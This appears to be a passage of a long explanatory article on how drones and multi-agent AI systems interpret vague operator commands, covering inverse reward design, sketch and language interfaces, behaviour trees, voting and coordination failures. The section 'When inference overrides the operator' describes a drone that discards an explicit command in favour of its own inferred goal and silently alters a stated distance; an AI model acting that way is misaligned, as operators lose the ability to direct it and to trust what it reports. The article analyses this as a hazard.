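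The approach has so far worked only in small worlds. CLIPS checks every possible goal, plan and command, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that this stops working when there are too many of them. They also designed the test problems themselves and used a simulated person to measure how useful its help was. An operator in a real valley may act for reasons unrelated to the search, such as moving the car out of the rain.

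### When a command meets a situation nobody foresaw

People state goals with certain circumstances in mind. The operator who said "Keep clear of the school" was thinking of an exam or a helicopter, and probably did not picture somebody lying injured on the playing field. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed inverse reward design for cases like this. A reward function is a formula that scores a robot's behaviour, and the robot tries to get the highest score it can. Their method treats the formula a designer writes as evidence about the formula the designer wants, interpreted in the context for which the designer wrote it.

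In one example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a formula that works well on dirt and grass. The robot then meets lava, which she never considered. Her formula has no penalty for lava, so a robot that follows it literally drives straight through.

The inference has the same form as the one about the operator's words, with Alice's formula in place of the words:

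P(written formula | true formula, training world) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the true formula's score for the behaviour that the written formula produces in the training world, which is the ground Alice had in mind. β is how good the robot assumes she is at writing formulas. She is therefore likely to write a formula that leads to good behaviour in that world. There was no lava there, so a true formula with a huge penalty for lava would have led to the same behaviour as one with no penalty. Both explain what she wrote equally well, so the robot should be very uncertain about lava but fairly sure about dirt and grass.

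The robot also has to use this uncertainty when it plans. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had it choose the route with the highest worst-case score across a sample of plausible formulas. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the general idea as preferring actions whose rewards vary little from one plausible formula to another. If the robot instead maximised its average score over all the plausible formulas, it would act as if it were following one averaged formula, and the uncertainty would have no effect.

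In simulated grid worlds with no lava in training and 5 percent lava in the test, robots using this method entered the lava less often than robots that took the formula literally. The method helped even when the designer had built no lava detector. All the methods did worse when software had to label each patch as dirt, grass or target, because the software sometimes labelled lava as the target. The experiments involved no human designers. The model also treats designers' mistakes as fairly simple, whereas a real operator may forget the same thing every time.

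This kind of caution also has a drawback, because a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. The robot also needs a reference point, because rewards are meaningful only relative to one another. If the reference point is its starting position, a very uncertain robot will stay there. That is sensible beside lava, but it would be a poor rule for a drone that has just seen someone collapsed on the school field. The drone may disturb the exam if it flies in, but the person may die if it stays away, so neither choice is cautious in itself.

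Later work gathers more evidence from the designer. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let people write a separate formula for each environment, then inferred a common formula from them. They studied users in a grid world and in robot motion planning. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) follows another of the original paper's suggestions and has the system ask the designer follow-up questions. Just as a designer can provide several formulas, an operator could give a few examples, such as "stay away during the exam, but go in if you see someone hurt."

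### From a paragraph to goals and constraints

A planning program can only use a command like "search the valley before dark" once it has been translated into goals and constraints. The goals might be finding people early, with a high weight, and covering the area evenly, with a lower one. The constraints might be a latest landing time and a minimum distance from the school. In *A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language*, Tambwekar, Dodeja and colleagues (2023) trained a model to extract goals and constraints from ordinary writing. Their starting point was the military idea of commander's intent.

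The researchers used the board game Risk, in which players place troops on a map and fight for territory. Each participant placed 14 troops, rated six goals from −100 to 100, chose up to eight constraints, and then described the strategy in writing. One goal was to maximise battles, which a player who wanted to avoid fighting would rate low. The researchers collected 1,053 examples from 230 people, with descriptions averaging about 99 words. Because the players recorded their own intentions, the researchers could compare each interpretation with what the writer had meant, which few studies of vague instructions can do.

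Tambwekar and colleagues adapted RoBERTa, a language model with only 125 million parameters, and tested it on 30 examples it had not seen. They gave the same task to ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, and to 114 people, who produced 270 usable answers.

| Reader | Goals correct, of 6 | Constraints correct, of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 2.76 | 5.53 |
| People | 1.87 | 4.28 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 2.10 | 3.80 |

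The small model scored higher on both measures, but it still got fewer than half the goals right. The task sorted each goal's rating into one of five bands, so random guessing would get 1.2 of the six goals right on average. The human readers did not do much better than that. Tambwekar and colleagues suspect that players used the rating scale differently, so that one player's 60 meant the same as another's 90. The constraint scores look better partly because players who chose fewer than eight constraints left some slots blank, and correctly predicting a blank probably counts as a success.

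The comparison with people is also limited. The model had learned from about a thousand examples of the game, while the human readers had only a tutorial and one worked example. They were not experienced players, let alone officers who knew the writer. The participants who wrote the descriptions had first filled in the list of goals and constraints, which probably made their wording closer to the official terms than an operator's would be.

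Telling the model where the player had placed troops raised its accuracy on constraints from 65.3 to 68.2 percent, which also suggests that actions help explain words. The fixed list of six goals is a more serious limitation, because the translation leaves out any aim that isn't on the list, just as the drone's calculation left out the campfire.

This form is still useful for an agent's interpretation of a command. Holder cites an experiment by Winner and colleagues (2007) that compared two kinds of commander's intent statement: one prescribed particular courses of action, and the other ranked priorities such as risk and cost. People given the priorities interpreted the intent more similarly and adapted better. For the drones, that would mean stating how much an early find matters relative to complete coverage.

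### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Companies that train general-purpose models have written rules for how to interpret a request. OpenAI's *Model Spec* tells models to respect both the wording of an instruction and the intent behind it. They should consider which of their actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask where appropriate. The document also ranks instructions by authority, with OpenAI's first, then those of the developer who built the application, then the user's. A lower-ranked instruction does not apply if it conflicts with either the wording or the implied intent of a higher-ranked one.

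Context can override some of the document's defaults. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly allows swearing, which the defaults otherwise rule out. OpenAI says it wrote defaults because a model could in theory derive the answers from broad principles, but doing so on the fly would make its behaviour less predictable.

OpenAI added rules for agents in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Under these rules, an agent should act only within a scope the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, much as a consultant works under a contract. The scope covers the permitted actions, the intermediate goals and the costs. The agent should also prefer reversible actions and disclose irreversible ones. The notes on the December 2025 and August 2026 updates mention no change to these rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that agents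 will have to fill in missing details and should control side effects as they do so.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks the company's model, Claude, to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally. Claude should attend to people's underlying goals and unstated standards, but also respect their right to make their own decisions. Anthropic treats the document as the final authority on Claude's behaviour, and wants its other instructions to Claude to be consistent with both the constitution's letter and its spirit.

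Neither company wants its models to interpret instructions purely literally, and neither gives a formula for how far to go beyond the words. These documents also describe how the models are meant to behave, which may differ from what they do. OpenAI states that its models do not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*, so an operator can't assume that a drone running one of them will follow it.

### When inference overrides the operator

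An agent that fills gaps confidently may replace the operator's aim with its own, even without any ill will. In the valley calculation, suppose the drone has seen so many missing walkers that its prior for finding people is 0.99. This time the operator says, "Cover every part of the valley evenly." The drone gives those words a likelihood of 0.6 if the operator wants even coverage and only 0.02 if the operator wants to find people. That 30 to 1 ratio favours even coverage, but the posterior for finding people is still about 0.77. The drone would conclude that the operator didn't really mean the command, and search the footpaths.

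The operator can no longer direct the drone with a plain sentence, even though the drone is applying Bayes' rule correctly and, with an accurate prior, might be right more often than not. The operator may know something that no earlier search involved, and people give unusual orders when the situation is unusual. Wrongly guessing a detail the operator left open is much easier to forgive than choosing to disregard what the operator said.

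People misspeak, which is one reason for an agent to infer what a command means. If an operator orders a drone to stay 3,000 metres from a school in the middle of a valley four kilometres long, the order rules out the whole search, and the operator almost certainly meant 300 metres. Under the *Model Spec*, an instruction does not apply if the model suspects that the instruction is mistaken. This exception is necessary, but it is also the one that an overconfident agent would use most. Even if the drone is right to change 3,000 to 300, an operator who isn't told will still believe that it is three kilometres from the school.

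A reasonable compromise is for the agent to infer what the command leaves open, but to treat its words as limits that it does not cross based on a guess about what the operator wants. The list of goals and constraints can help if it records where each entry came from. For example, "Land before dark" came from the operator, while "Search the stream first" came from the drone's own estimate of what the operator wanted, so the drone should drop the stream search as soon as the operator says otherwise.

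## How does a sketch or a spoken order become a plan for many robots?

Software has to turn goals and constraints such as "search the stream first" into coordinates, times and a division of labour for the drones, usually in stages. It records speech, reads text or traces a stylus, then ties the words and marks to real places and objects, which engineers call grounding. Next it builds a structured task that a machine can run, assigns the parts to robots, checks the result against rules, and executes it. Designers merge or reorder these stages, but every system fills in missing details, often without telling the operator.

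Suppose the operator in the valley draws a loop on a tablet map and says, "Search this before dark." Speech software transcribes the order, and a map program converts the loop into coordinates. A language model classifies the task as an area search and looks up the time of sunset. A default setting supplies the altitude. An assignment program gives drone 4 the farthest strip because it has the fullest battery, and a rule checker rejects any route that passes too close to the school. The later programs receive only the output of the earlier ones, not the operator's voice or drawing, so an early mistake usually reaches the drones.

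### What a drawing settles

Drawings are good at specifying place, direction and shape. *SketchPlan* (Norelius, Feldman and Schwager, 2025) gives the example of guiding a robot to one patch of a plain floor, which is hard to describe in words but easy to mark. The operator in the valley could similarly circle a nameless stand of trees, but the circle wouldn't convey a deadline or the reason for the search. A line along the eastern ridge is harder to interpret, because it could mean a route to fly, a boundary not to cross or the edge of the search area.

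Military planners partly solve this problem by pairing a course-of-action sketch, which shows on a map what each unit will do and where, with a written statement. The statement gives timings that would be difficult to draw and explains the purpose of each unit's task, which officers put into words even when they share a set of standard map symbols.

People also don't draw to scale. Skubic, Bailey and Chronis (2003) therefore ignored the exact path and extracted only qualitative information when they built a handheld interface for directing a robot with a sketched route map. In *Qualitative Analysis of Sketched Route Maps*, Skubic, Blisard and colleagues described routes by their position relative to landmarks. With this description, a robot can pass a hut on the correct side even if the operator drew the hut twice as far away as it is, because the robot's sensors supply the distance.

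*Using a hand-drawn sketch to control a team of robots* (Skubic, Anderson and colleagues, 2007) extended the idea to several robots. The user draws a map of the scene on a tablet, adds the robots in roughly their starting positions, and draws paths or marks targets for them. The robots' sensor readings appear on the same sketch, so the user can see when the drawing doesn't match the room. Most people in the usability study liked the interface, which is some evidence that it was comfortable to use but says very little about how well the robots interpreted the sketches.

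### Drawing on the drone's own view

SketchPlan lets a user draw on the picture from a drone's forward camera. This is quicker than sketching on a map, which shows the ground from above, but the drawing is harder to interpret. For example, if a drone flies straight ahead, its exact path on the picture is almost a single dot in the middle, but people asked to draw that flight draw a vertical line.

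Norelius and colleagues trained two programs to turn a human sketch into a flight path. The first converts the sketch into the line that the intended path would make on the camera image. The second, a diffusion model, starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a three-dimensional path that fits both the converted line and the distances in the image. It was trained on 32,562 simulated paths, each three metres long. Only 872 of these had a human sketch, and drawing those sketches took about two hours. In a simulated space absent from the training data, 10.7 percent of the resulting paths hit something, compared with 27.8 percent when the researchers fed the raw sketches straight into the second program.

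Here, the details missing from the drawing come from the training data and the camera image. The training data show what people tend to mean by a gentle curve, for example, and the image shows the obstacles. The same drawing can therefore produce different flights in different rooms. Maneuvers that were rare in the training data cause errors. One user drew a turn of nearly 90 degrees and got a much gentler one, because the program that generated the training flights rarely produced such sharp turns.

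On a real drone, users completed all five attempts on an easy obstacle course, all five on a medium one and two of five on a hard one, where the drone tended to get stuck in front of a ladder and a gate. Before each flight, the user noted which side of the obstacles the drone should pass on and whether it should climb, descend or stay level. In the twelve completed attempts, the drone kept to the intended side eleven times and the intended altitude ten times. Few robot experiments record what the operator intends before the robot moves, so these modest results are unusually informative. However, the side and altitude counts exclude the three failed attempts, and the researchers drew all the training sketches themselves, so the system may misread other people's sketches.

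### Gestures for a hundred robots

A system can also give every mark a fixed meaning in advance. *Command and Control of a Large Scale Swarm Using Natural Human Interfaces* (Williamson, Taranta and colleagues, 2023) describes one that did this in field experiments run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The operator draws a gesture on a three-dimensional map. Software matches it to one of a set of tactics, such as scanning a building or following a route, and takes the centre of the gesture as the location. A window then opens for the remaining details, which for an overhead scan are the altitude, the spacing between waypoints and the number of robots. A server breaks the tactic into simple steps, and the robots bid for them, so that each step goes to the robot best placed to do it.

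The operator has to choose a route, an exploration zone or a no-go zone, so the line on the ridge is no longer ambiguous. Drawing a lasso around some robots restricts a tactic to them, and drawing a line between two tactics puts them in order. Without these marks, the sketch would not show which robots should carry out a tactic or when.

The team also built a version for an augmented-reality headset, which overlays virtual objects on the wearer's view. The operator draws in the air with a finger. Because this version has no keyboard, the system always uses its default details. If the gesture doesn't land on a virtual building, the software places the tactic where the operator is standing. One user complained, "I drew at the wrong location. Now there's a tactic at my feet."

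The first experiment, in 2020, lasted 14 days and used up to 80 robots, which found only about 20 percent of the markers that stood for people and defences. The second, in 2021, lasted 18 days, with 60 robots active in normal operation and close to 100 in stress tests. In one run, the robots found more than 600 markers in twenty minutes. By then the team had also fixed its radios and stocked spare batteries, so the improvement can't be credited to the interface.

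The regular operators were two researchers from the project. About 15 visitors tried the interfaces in the first experiment and about 30 in the second. Gestures worked well for the main operator, whose drawings had trained the recogniser, but often failed for visitors, many of whom asked for a button instead. Williamson and colleagues expect that recording each operator's gestures beforehand would solve this. That would probably help, but they did not test it, and some visitors also had trouble remembering the gestures.

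### Working out what to look for

Spoken orders often omit the objects that matter. In *Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments* (2025), Cladera, Ravichandran and colleagues tested a drone and a wheeled ground robot on seven missions stated in ordinary language. In one, a user told the ground robot, "I got reports that the bridge was blocked. Go check." A language model in the robot's planning system inferred that the robot should look for the bridge, cars, trucks, bicycles, pedestrians, traffic cones, debris and barriers. The robot drove to the bridge, found a cone, a car and a person, and reported that the way was probably blocked.

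The user never defined "blocked", so in practice it meant whatever was on the list. The list has no entry for a hole in the deck, and finding one would have depended on a second model that describes the camera images. In the valley, a list of "person, jacket, rucksack" would similarly determine what the drones look for when told to search, and a drone might fly past a walking pole because it isn't listed.

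In another mission, the user asked about a black vehicle at the end of a driveway, but the vehicle was at the beginning. The robot found it in both attempts. This was a sensible correction of the operator's words, since the vehicle's colour and presence in the driveway identified it well enough.

Working alone, the ground robot completed nine of eleven attempts at five missions, using an imperfect map made from satellite images. Both failures came on a trip of over a kilometre. In one, blowing leaves disrupted the laser scanner that tracked the robot's position, and in the other the robot lost its connection to the language model.

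Cladera and colleagues then tested the drone and ground robot together. They ordered the system to "triage" a chemical spill about 100 metres away in a given direction, leaving it to infer that it should look for barrels and people. When the drone mapped the area first, the team succeeded in five of six attempts. The ground robot failed all three attempts without any map and succeeded in all three with a complete one. Although there were few trials, the contrast is large enough that luck is an unlikely explanation. The language model could infer what a chemical spill looks like, but it needed the drone's map to locate the roads.

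The labour was already divided, though. The drone followed waypoints that the researchers had chosen to keep it away from unsafe areas. *HEROIC* (2026), a later study of robots that share their findings in ordinary language, points out that the drone's role was settled before the mission. The earlier system can also run several ground robots, but they don't coordinate, so two of them could drive to the same barrel.

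### Behaviour trees

Once the software has a goal and a set of objects, it must put the task in a form a robot can run. Many systems use a behaviour tree, a branching program that the robot runs through repeatedly as it works. Each branch ends in an action, such as "fly to the next strip", or a condition, such as "battery below 30 percent". The joints where branches meet control the order in which they run. A joint called a sequence runs its branches one after another and stops if one fails, while a joint called a fallback tries its branches in turn until one works.

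A simple tree for one drone in the valley could be a fallback with three branches:

1. If the camera shows a person, hover and call the operator.
2. If the battery is low, fly home.
3. Otherwise, search the next strip.

A drone with this tree stays with the walker even as its battery runs down. Swapping the first two branches makes it leave the walker and fly home. Both versions are correctly written programs. The operator's command didn't say which branch should come first, so the person or program writing the tree has to choose.

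*CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026) uses language models to write such trees for swarms of simulated robots. It translates a spoken or typed command into English and passes it through a safety filter meant to reject dangerous requests. A language model then writes the tree from a list of permitted actions and conditions. Finally, a parser checks the tree's structure and rejects it if it is badly formed or contains an action outside the list.

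They compared eleven fairly small models that can run on modest hardware, and trained one of them further on 2,063 artificial pairs of commands and trees. They then tested it on 50 new commands. With no examples in the prompt, the parser accepted none of the original model's trees and 72 percent of the trained model's. With two examples, it accepted 94 percent before training and 98 percent after. Most of the difficulty was evidently in learning the format, and the stronger models of late 2026 would probably have less trouble with that.

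An accepted tree can still do the wrong thing, as the two versions above show, and Majeed and Majid acknowledge this. They measured how closely the text of each tree resembled a reference tree, but left running the trees and checking whether they meet the user's intent to future work. They also did not test the safety filter separately.

### Who does what

In *TACOS* (Nazzari, Rubinacci and Lovera, 2025), a language model also assigns tasks to the drones. A Coordinator model reads the operator's command, explains its reasoning and writes a list of tasks. A Supervisor model takes the list, follows the state of the drones and issues the next action to each one every few tens of seconds. The drones have five actions: take off, go to a point, start tracking a target, stop tracking it, and land. Ordinary control software carries out each action and avoids collisions.

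The researchers simulated a search for a suspect hiding in one of 15 parked cars, with a drone failing partway through. They ran each version of the system 50 times with 6, 12 and 20 drones. The two-model version succeeded more often than a single model doing both jobs, which tended to give the same action to different drones. It also did better than a version in which the Supervisor received the task list without the Coordinator's reasoning. That Supervisor tended to send drones out one at a time when they could have worked in parallel. Armies pass the purpose down with the task for a similar benefit, though here the gain was in timing and the Supervisor didn't change the plan.

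They then flew three real drones in an indoor arena with a small map of parks, a villa and a business district. The operator asked them to find a lost dog, starting with the most likely areas. In all ten repetitions the Coordinator chose the parks over the business district. The operator then asked the drones to keep watching the dog and notify the owner. The system sometimes gave the job to the nearest drone and sometimes to one farther away. In some runs it had two drones watch the dog and sent the third to the villa, presumably because none of the five actions sends a message.

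Any of these responses might satisfy the operator, but the operator can't rely on getting the same one again. If the third drone was still needed elsewhere, its trip to the villa would be an unwelcome surprise. Nazzari and colleagues found that more specific instructions made the system more consistent. That finding is useful, but applying it returns some of the work to the operator. The test was also fairly easy in that the software already had the position of every landmark and target, and the drones did not have to recognise anything.

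### What a mathematical guarantee covers

Language models are slow and sometimes wrong, so engineers prefer not to let them steer. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UAVGENT*, separate the two jobs more strictly. A language model turns the operator's command into a reference position for each drone, and at intervals it compares the drones' formation with the command and corrects it. Between those checks, a conventional controller on each drone keeps it in place using only the positions of its neighbours:

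uᵢ = Σⱼ [(pⱼ − pᵢ) − (pⱼʳ − pᵢʳ)]

Here uᵢ is the velocity command for drone i, pᵢ is its position and pᵢʳ is its reference position. The sum runs over every neighbour j within sensing range. The first bracket is where the neighbour is relative to the drone, and the second is where it should be. If a neighbour should be two metres to the east but is five metres to the east, the three-metre difference adds an eastward push to the drone's velocity command.

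Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on the error e, which combines the errors in all these relative positions, at a time t after the last check:

‖e(t)‖ ≤ e^(−λt) ‖e(0)‖ + (w/λ)(1 − e^(−λt))

(The e in e^(−λt) is the constant 2.718, rounded to three decimal places.) The first term is what remains of the starting error, which shrinks at a rate λ that depends on which drones can sense each other. The second term is the error caused by wind and other disturbances no larger than w. With invented figures of λ = 0.5 per second, w = 0.2 metres per second and a starting error of 10 metres, the error after ten seconds is at most about 0.47 metres. The proof assumes that no drone gains or loses a neighbour between checks and that the formation can follow the targets' movement, although the simulated drones coped when those conditions failed.

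The guarantee covers how well the drones hold their assigned positions, not whether those positions are the ones the operator wanted. If the language model picks the wrong side valley, the six drones will still hold their formation over it. A further result accounts for the language model's error, but only by assuming that the error stays below some limit.

The model's prompts supply the details needed to turn a command into positions. If the operator names no formation, the model uses a grid. If the operator gives no spacing, one instruction sets it to 2 and another, for a later step, sets it to 1 metre. The first probably takes precedence, but an operator would have to read the prompts to find out.

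Zhang and colleagues simulated three searches for a missing person in a forest and three car chases. In search mode, the system sent each drone to a random point within the search area, then to a new one whenever it found nothing. This matches neither of the two main readings of the valley command. More importantly, when one drone found the person, all the others flew over and formed a circle or a cube around them. That may help rescuers see the spot, but in the valley it would also end the search of the remaining strips.

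### Rewriting the order

A command can also fail because the machine that receives it was trained on a different kind of language. Navigators are models that fly a drone using written directions and a camera. Researchers train them on detailed directions such as "proceed straight for 30 meters until reaching the gray rectangular building", but people tend to say things like "Fly toward the building ahead." In *Speaking the Navigator's Language*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 203 simulated flights and had 16 people write a natural instruction for each. The navigator reached its destination in 31.03 percent of the flights with the original directions and in 11.33 percent with the ones people wrote.

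Their remedy, the Trajectory-Grounded Instruction Translator (TGIT), rewrites the order before it reaches the navigator and leaves the navigator unchanged. To train it, they had a language model shorten the original directions in the style of the human ones. They kept the cases where the navigator succeeded with the long version and failed with the short one, because there it could clearly fly the route and the wording caused the failure. The translator proposed three rewrites of each short instruction, and the navigator flew all of them in simulation. The researchers then trained the translator to favour the rewrites that brought the navigator closest to the goal by the most efficient path. They repeated this for five rounds of 20 cases each.

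| Instructions | Flights that reached the goal |
|---|---|
| Original, detailed | 31.03% |
| Shortened by a language model | 15.27% |
| Shortened, then rewritten by TGIT | 37.93% |
| Written by people | 11.33% |
| Written by people, then rewritten by TGIT | 32.51% |

The gain over the short instructions is far too large to be chance, but the lead over the original directions, 77 of 203 flights (37.93 percent) against 63 (31.03 percent), could easily be luck. The last row also needs some caution, because one passage of the paper describes the test on human instructions as not yet done, although the abstract and the results report it.

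These flights took place in the scene that supplied the training cases. In scenes new to both programs, TGIT raised the success rate from 4.95 to 20.79 percent. Better wording can't give a navigator skills it lacks, and TGIT helped much less with two other navigators, one of which never reached its goal in new scenes under any instructions.

Training rewarded the translator when the navigator reached the right place, not when the description was true, so the translator fills gaps with whatever wording gets this particular navigator there. It works from the short order and one or more camera images, so a distance or a building's colour in the rewritten order may be partly a guess. A correct guess does no harm, but if the guess is wrong, the navigator receives a precise order to go to the wrong building, with nothing to mark which details the translator added.

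### Fixed menus and free generation

A fixed menu of team behaviours is predictable. An overhead scan with the same settings will follow much the same pattern each time, and an operator can learn it in an afternoon. But the operator can only use tactics that someone has already built. If the menu offers only an overhead scan with regular spacing, the operator in the valley has chosen to cover the area evenly, perhaps without realising there was an alternative, such as searching the most likely places first.

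Free generation lets an operator make a simple request that the designers didn't have to anticipate. In TACOS, the operator asked drones looking for a lost dog to start with the most likely areas. But the number of possible plans grows quickly. Ten tactics give an operator ten behaviours to learn, while choosing one of ten actions at each of five steps gives 10⁵, or 100,000, possible plans. Nobody can learn them all, so the operator has to judge each plan as it comes, which is possible only if the system shows it in time.

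Several of these systems are in between. CommandSwarm and TACOS both limit the model to a list of actions but let it arrange them freely. This keeps the model from inventing an action that no robot can perform, but does much less to prevent a bad arrangement of permitted actions. In the valley, most of the serious mistakes would be bad arrangements: the wrong strip first, too many drones with the walker, or a drone that turns back too early.

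It is probably better to divide decisions between fixed rules and a language model according to how serious a mistake would be. Fixed rules that the operator has read should cover the distance from the school, the minimum battery for the flight home, and what a drone does after finding someone. A language model can propose the search order, because a poor order wastes time but a drone can still go back to the strips it missed. The sketch is useful for both if the operator says which lines are limits.

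### What these tests count as success

| System | Test | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm gestures | Two field experiments | Operators' comments, markers found |
| SketchPlan | 15 real attempts | Reaching the goal; matching the user's note on side and altitude |
| Air-ground team | 6 attempts with both robots | Completing the researchers' mission |
| CommandSwarm | 50 written commands | A valid tree, similar to a reference |
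| TACOS | 50 simulated runs per setting, 10 real runs | Completing the researchers' task |
| UAVGENT | 6 simulated scenarios | Tracking, searching and forming up as described |
| TGIT | 203 simulated flights | Ending within 20 metres of a set point |

In most of these tests, the researchers decided what a command meant and then checked whether the robots did it. That is a reasonable way to test engineering, but it relies on commands with one agreed meaning, which an operator's short command often lacks. Only SketchPlan recorded what the user wanted before the robot moved, and only for two details. A stronger test would give Shattuck's what-if test to the robots and to operators who did not build them, and would count lucky matches separately.

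The tests also don't cover disagreement within the team. In each of the multi-robot systems, a central program or a single lead robot interprets the command, and the others receive tasks, positions or labels to look for. None of the experiments had, for example, six drones that each used their own model to interpret "Search the valley before dark" and could disagree about what it meant.

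## What keeps many agents' readings compatible?

If the six drones choose independently between likeliest-first and even coverage, and each has a 0.9 probability of picking the reading the operator meant, all six pick it only 53 percent of the time. In nearly all the remaining cases the team splits, because the probability that all six pick the wrong reading is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

One drone could instead interpret the command for all six. The team then never splits, and it has the intended reading 90 percent of the time. In the other 10 percent, all six fly the wrong search, and nothing on the map would alert the operator because they all act consistently.

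A vote before take-off beats both methods. Each drone chooses a reading, sends its choice to the others, and then acts on whichever reading has the majority, with a coin toss to settle a tie. The team gets the intended reading whenever at least four drones choose it, and half the time when exactly three do:

P(right) = P(6) + P(5) + P(4) + ½ P(3) = 0.5314 + 0.3543 + 0.0984 + 0.0073 = 0.9914

| Method | All six on the intended reading | Team splits | All six on the wrong reading |
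|---|---|---|---|
| Each drone decides for itself | 53.1% | 46.9% | 0.0001% |
| One drone decides for all | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Majority vote | 99.1% | 0% | 0.9% |

The vote takes only six short messages, provided that every drone receives them. The operator or an orchestrator has to list the options first, because six language models given an open command could write six different plans, none with a majority. If the list omits the reading the operator meant, the drones cannot choose it.

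### Copies of one model make the same mistakes

The 99 percent figure assumes that the drones make mistakes independently, and copies of one language model probably don't. Their choices differ only because a model picks its words partly at random and each drone may have seen or heard something the others haven't. A vote averages out these accidental differences, but it doesn't correct a tendency that all the copies share, such as taking "search" to mean "look for a missing person".

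To estimate how much this matters, suppose that with probability c all six copies make the same choice, as if they were one drone, and otherwise they choose independently. The vote is then right with probability c × 0.900 + (1 − c) × 0.991.

| c (invented values) | Vote gives the intended reading | All six choose it without a vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 53.1% |
| 0.5 | 94.6% | 71.6% |
| 0.8 | 91.8% | 82.6% |
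| 1 | 90% | 90% |

As the copies become more alike, voting helps less, and agreement becomes weaker evidence that they chose correctly. A unanimous vote is almost certain to be right if the drones choose independently, but about one in fifteen is wrong when c is 0.5.

Voting can even make a team more likely to misread a command. The 0.9 is an average over many commands, and some will be harder. On the day of the dam release, drones that have mostly searched for lost walkers might each have only a 40 percent chance of choosing even coverage. A majority vote among six such drones, with ties broken at random, would choose it only 32 percent of the time, because voting favors the option each drone is already more likely to choose.

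Drones running different models should share fewer mistakes, but mixing models can also make a team perform worse. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 13 mixed teams on a web research benchmark. Mixed teams with an orchestrator scored on average 12.6 percentage points below teams made up entirely of the stronger model. Where the agents debated as equals, mixing raised scores by about two points, mostly because of the stronger model. These tests measured correct answers to clear questions, so they don't show whether a mixed team would be better at noticing that a command has a second reading.

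The drones should also vote before they discuss the command. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted a traceable error in the instructions of the agent that first received a team's task, then counted how many other agents adopted it. In its mathematical model, each neighbour that repeats the error gives an agent another chance to adopt it. If one neighbour persuades an agent with probability 0.3 (an invented figure), three neighbours persuade it with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. So once a drone has heard three teammates propose the footpaths, its vote is no longer independent, and counting it as independent would exaggerate the team's confidence.

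### Flappy Bird and the semiconductor shortage

In working systems, agents often disagree because each received only part of the command. Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, gave an example in jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025). A user asks for a copy of Flappy Bird, a phone game in which a bird flies between green pipes. One agent has to build the background, with the pipes and collision zones, and another has to make the bird. The first produces something that looks like a Mario game, and the second produces a bird from a different game. Each has done roughly what its instructions asked, but the two parts don't fit together.

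Cognition's example is hypothetical, but Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a failure that did occur. The company's research tool has a lead agent that divides a question among subagents, which search in parallel. In early versions, the lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent investigated the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. The instruction left the subagents to choose the period themselves and didn't specify who should cover what.

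To measure how often such problems occur, Kim and colleagues used the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues had developed. It lists 14 ways in which teams of language-model agents fail and groups them into faulty specification, misalignment between agents, and poor verification. Raters using it reportedly agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

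Kim and colleagues count misread messages, conflicting task allocations and agents with different versions of the current state as coordination failures. The rate of these failures was 1.8 percent in teams with an orchestrator, 3.2 percent in teams of equals and 12.4 percent in hybrid teams, where the agents had an orchestrator and also talked to one another. Using both channels evidently creates new chances for confusion.

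Agents that worked without any communication had a rate of zero by definition, because agents that exchange no messages can't misread one. They can still produce a bird and a background that don't match. Their rate of context omission, which means overlooking something already established, better shows what they lacked. It was 24.1 percent, compared with 8.3 percent for agents with an orchestrator.

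### What "17.2 times" measures

Kim and colleagues compared a lone agent with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using nine models and six benchmarks that ranged from financial analysis to repairing software. Independent teams, in which a program joined the agents' outputs without comparing them, amplified errors 17.2 times. Centralised teams, in which an orchestrator checked the work, amplified them 4.4 times. The factor was 7.8 for decentralised teams, which debated as equals, and 5.1 for hybrid teams, which combined an orchestrator with debate.

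The factor of 17 for independent teams is an estimate, based on the tokens in the agents' logs, of how much extra work comes from failures of coordination. It isn't a ratio of failure rates. The lone agents failed 53.4 percent of their tasks, so no team could fail even twice as often. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of failure rates at only about 1.1 to 1.3. Their average success rates imply that centralised teams failed about as often as a lone agent, and independent teams 1.18 times as often.

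The larger figure has other weaknesses. Kim and colleagues estimated one factor for each kind of team and applied it to all six benchmarks. Once they allowed for other features of the teams, such as efficiency, the factor by itself did not significantly predict success. Independent teams also have the highest factor, which is odd because the factor is defined by failures of coordination and their recorded rate of such failures is zero. The evidence that some checking is better than none is much firmer. Independent teams succeeded in 37.0 percent of tasks, and the other three kinds in 45 to 48 percent.

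*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves an upper limit on the ratio of a team's failure rate to a single agent's. If n agents work on separate parts of a job, each makes an error with probability p, and any surviving error spoils the result, the team's failure rate is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This is at most n times p, so the ratio is at most n. For six drones with p at 0.1, the team's failure rate is 47 percent, or 4.7 times the rate for one drone. The paper cites the factors of 17.2 and 4.4 alongside its own, although they measure different things.

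The proof also has a version with a central agent that detects each error with probability d. If that agent catches and corrects three errors in four, each drone has a 0.025 probability of an uncorrected error, and the six drones' failure rate falls to 14 percent. This supports using a central check, but only for errors the central agent can recognise. An orchestrator that runs the same model as the drones may misread the command the same way and miss the error.

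### One agent with the same budget

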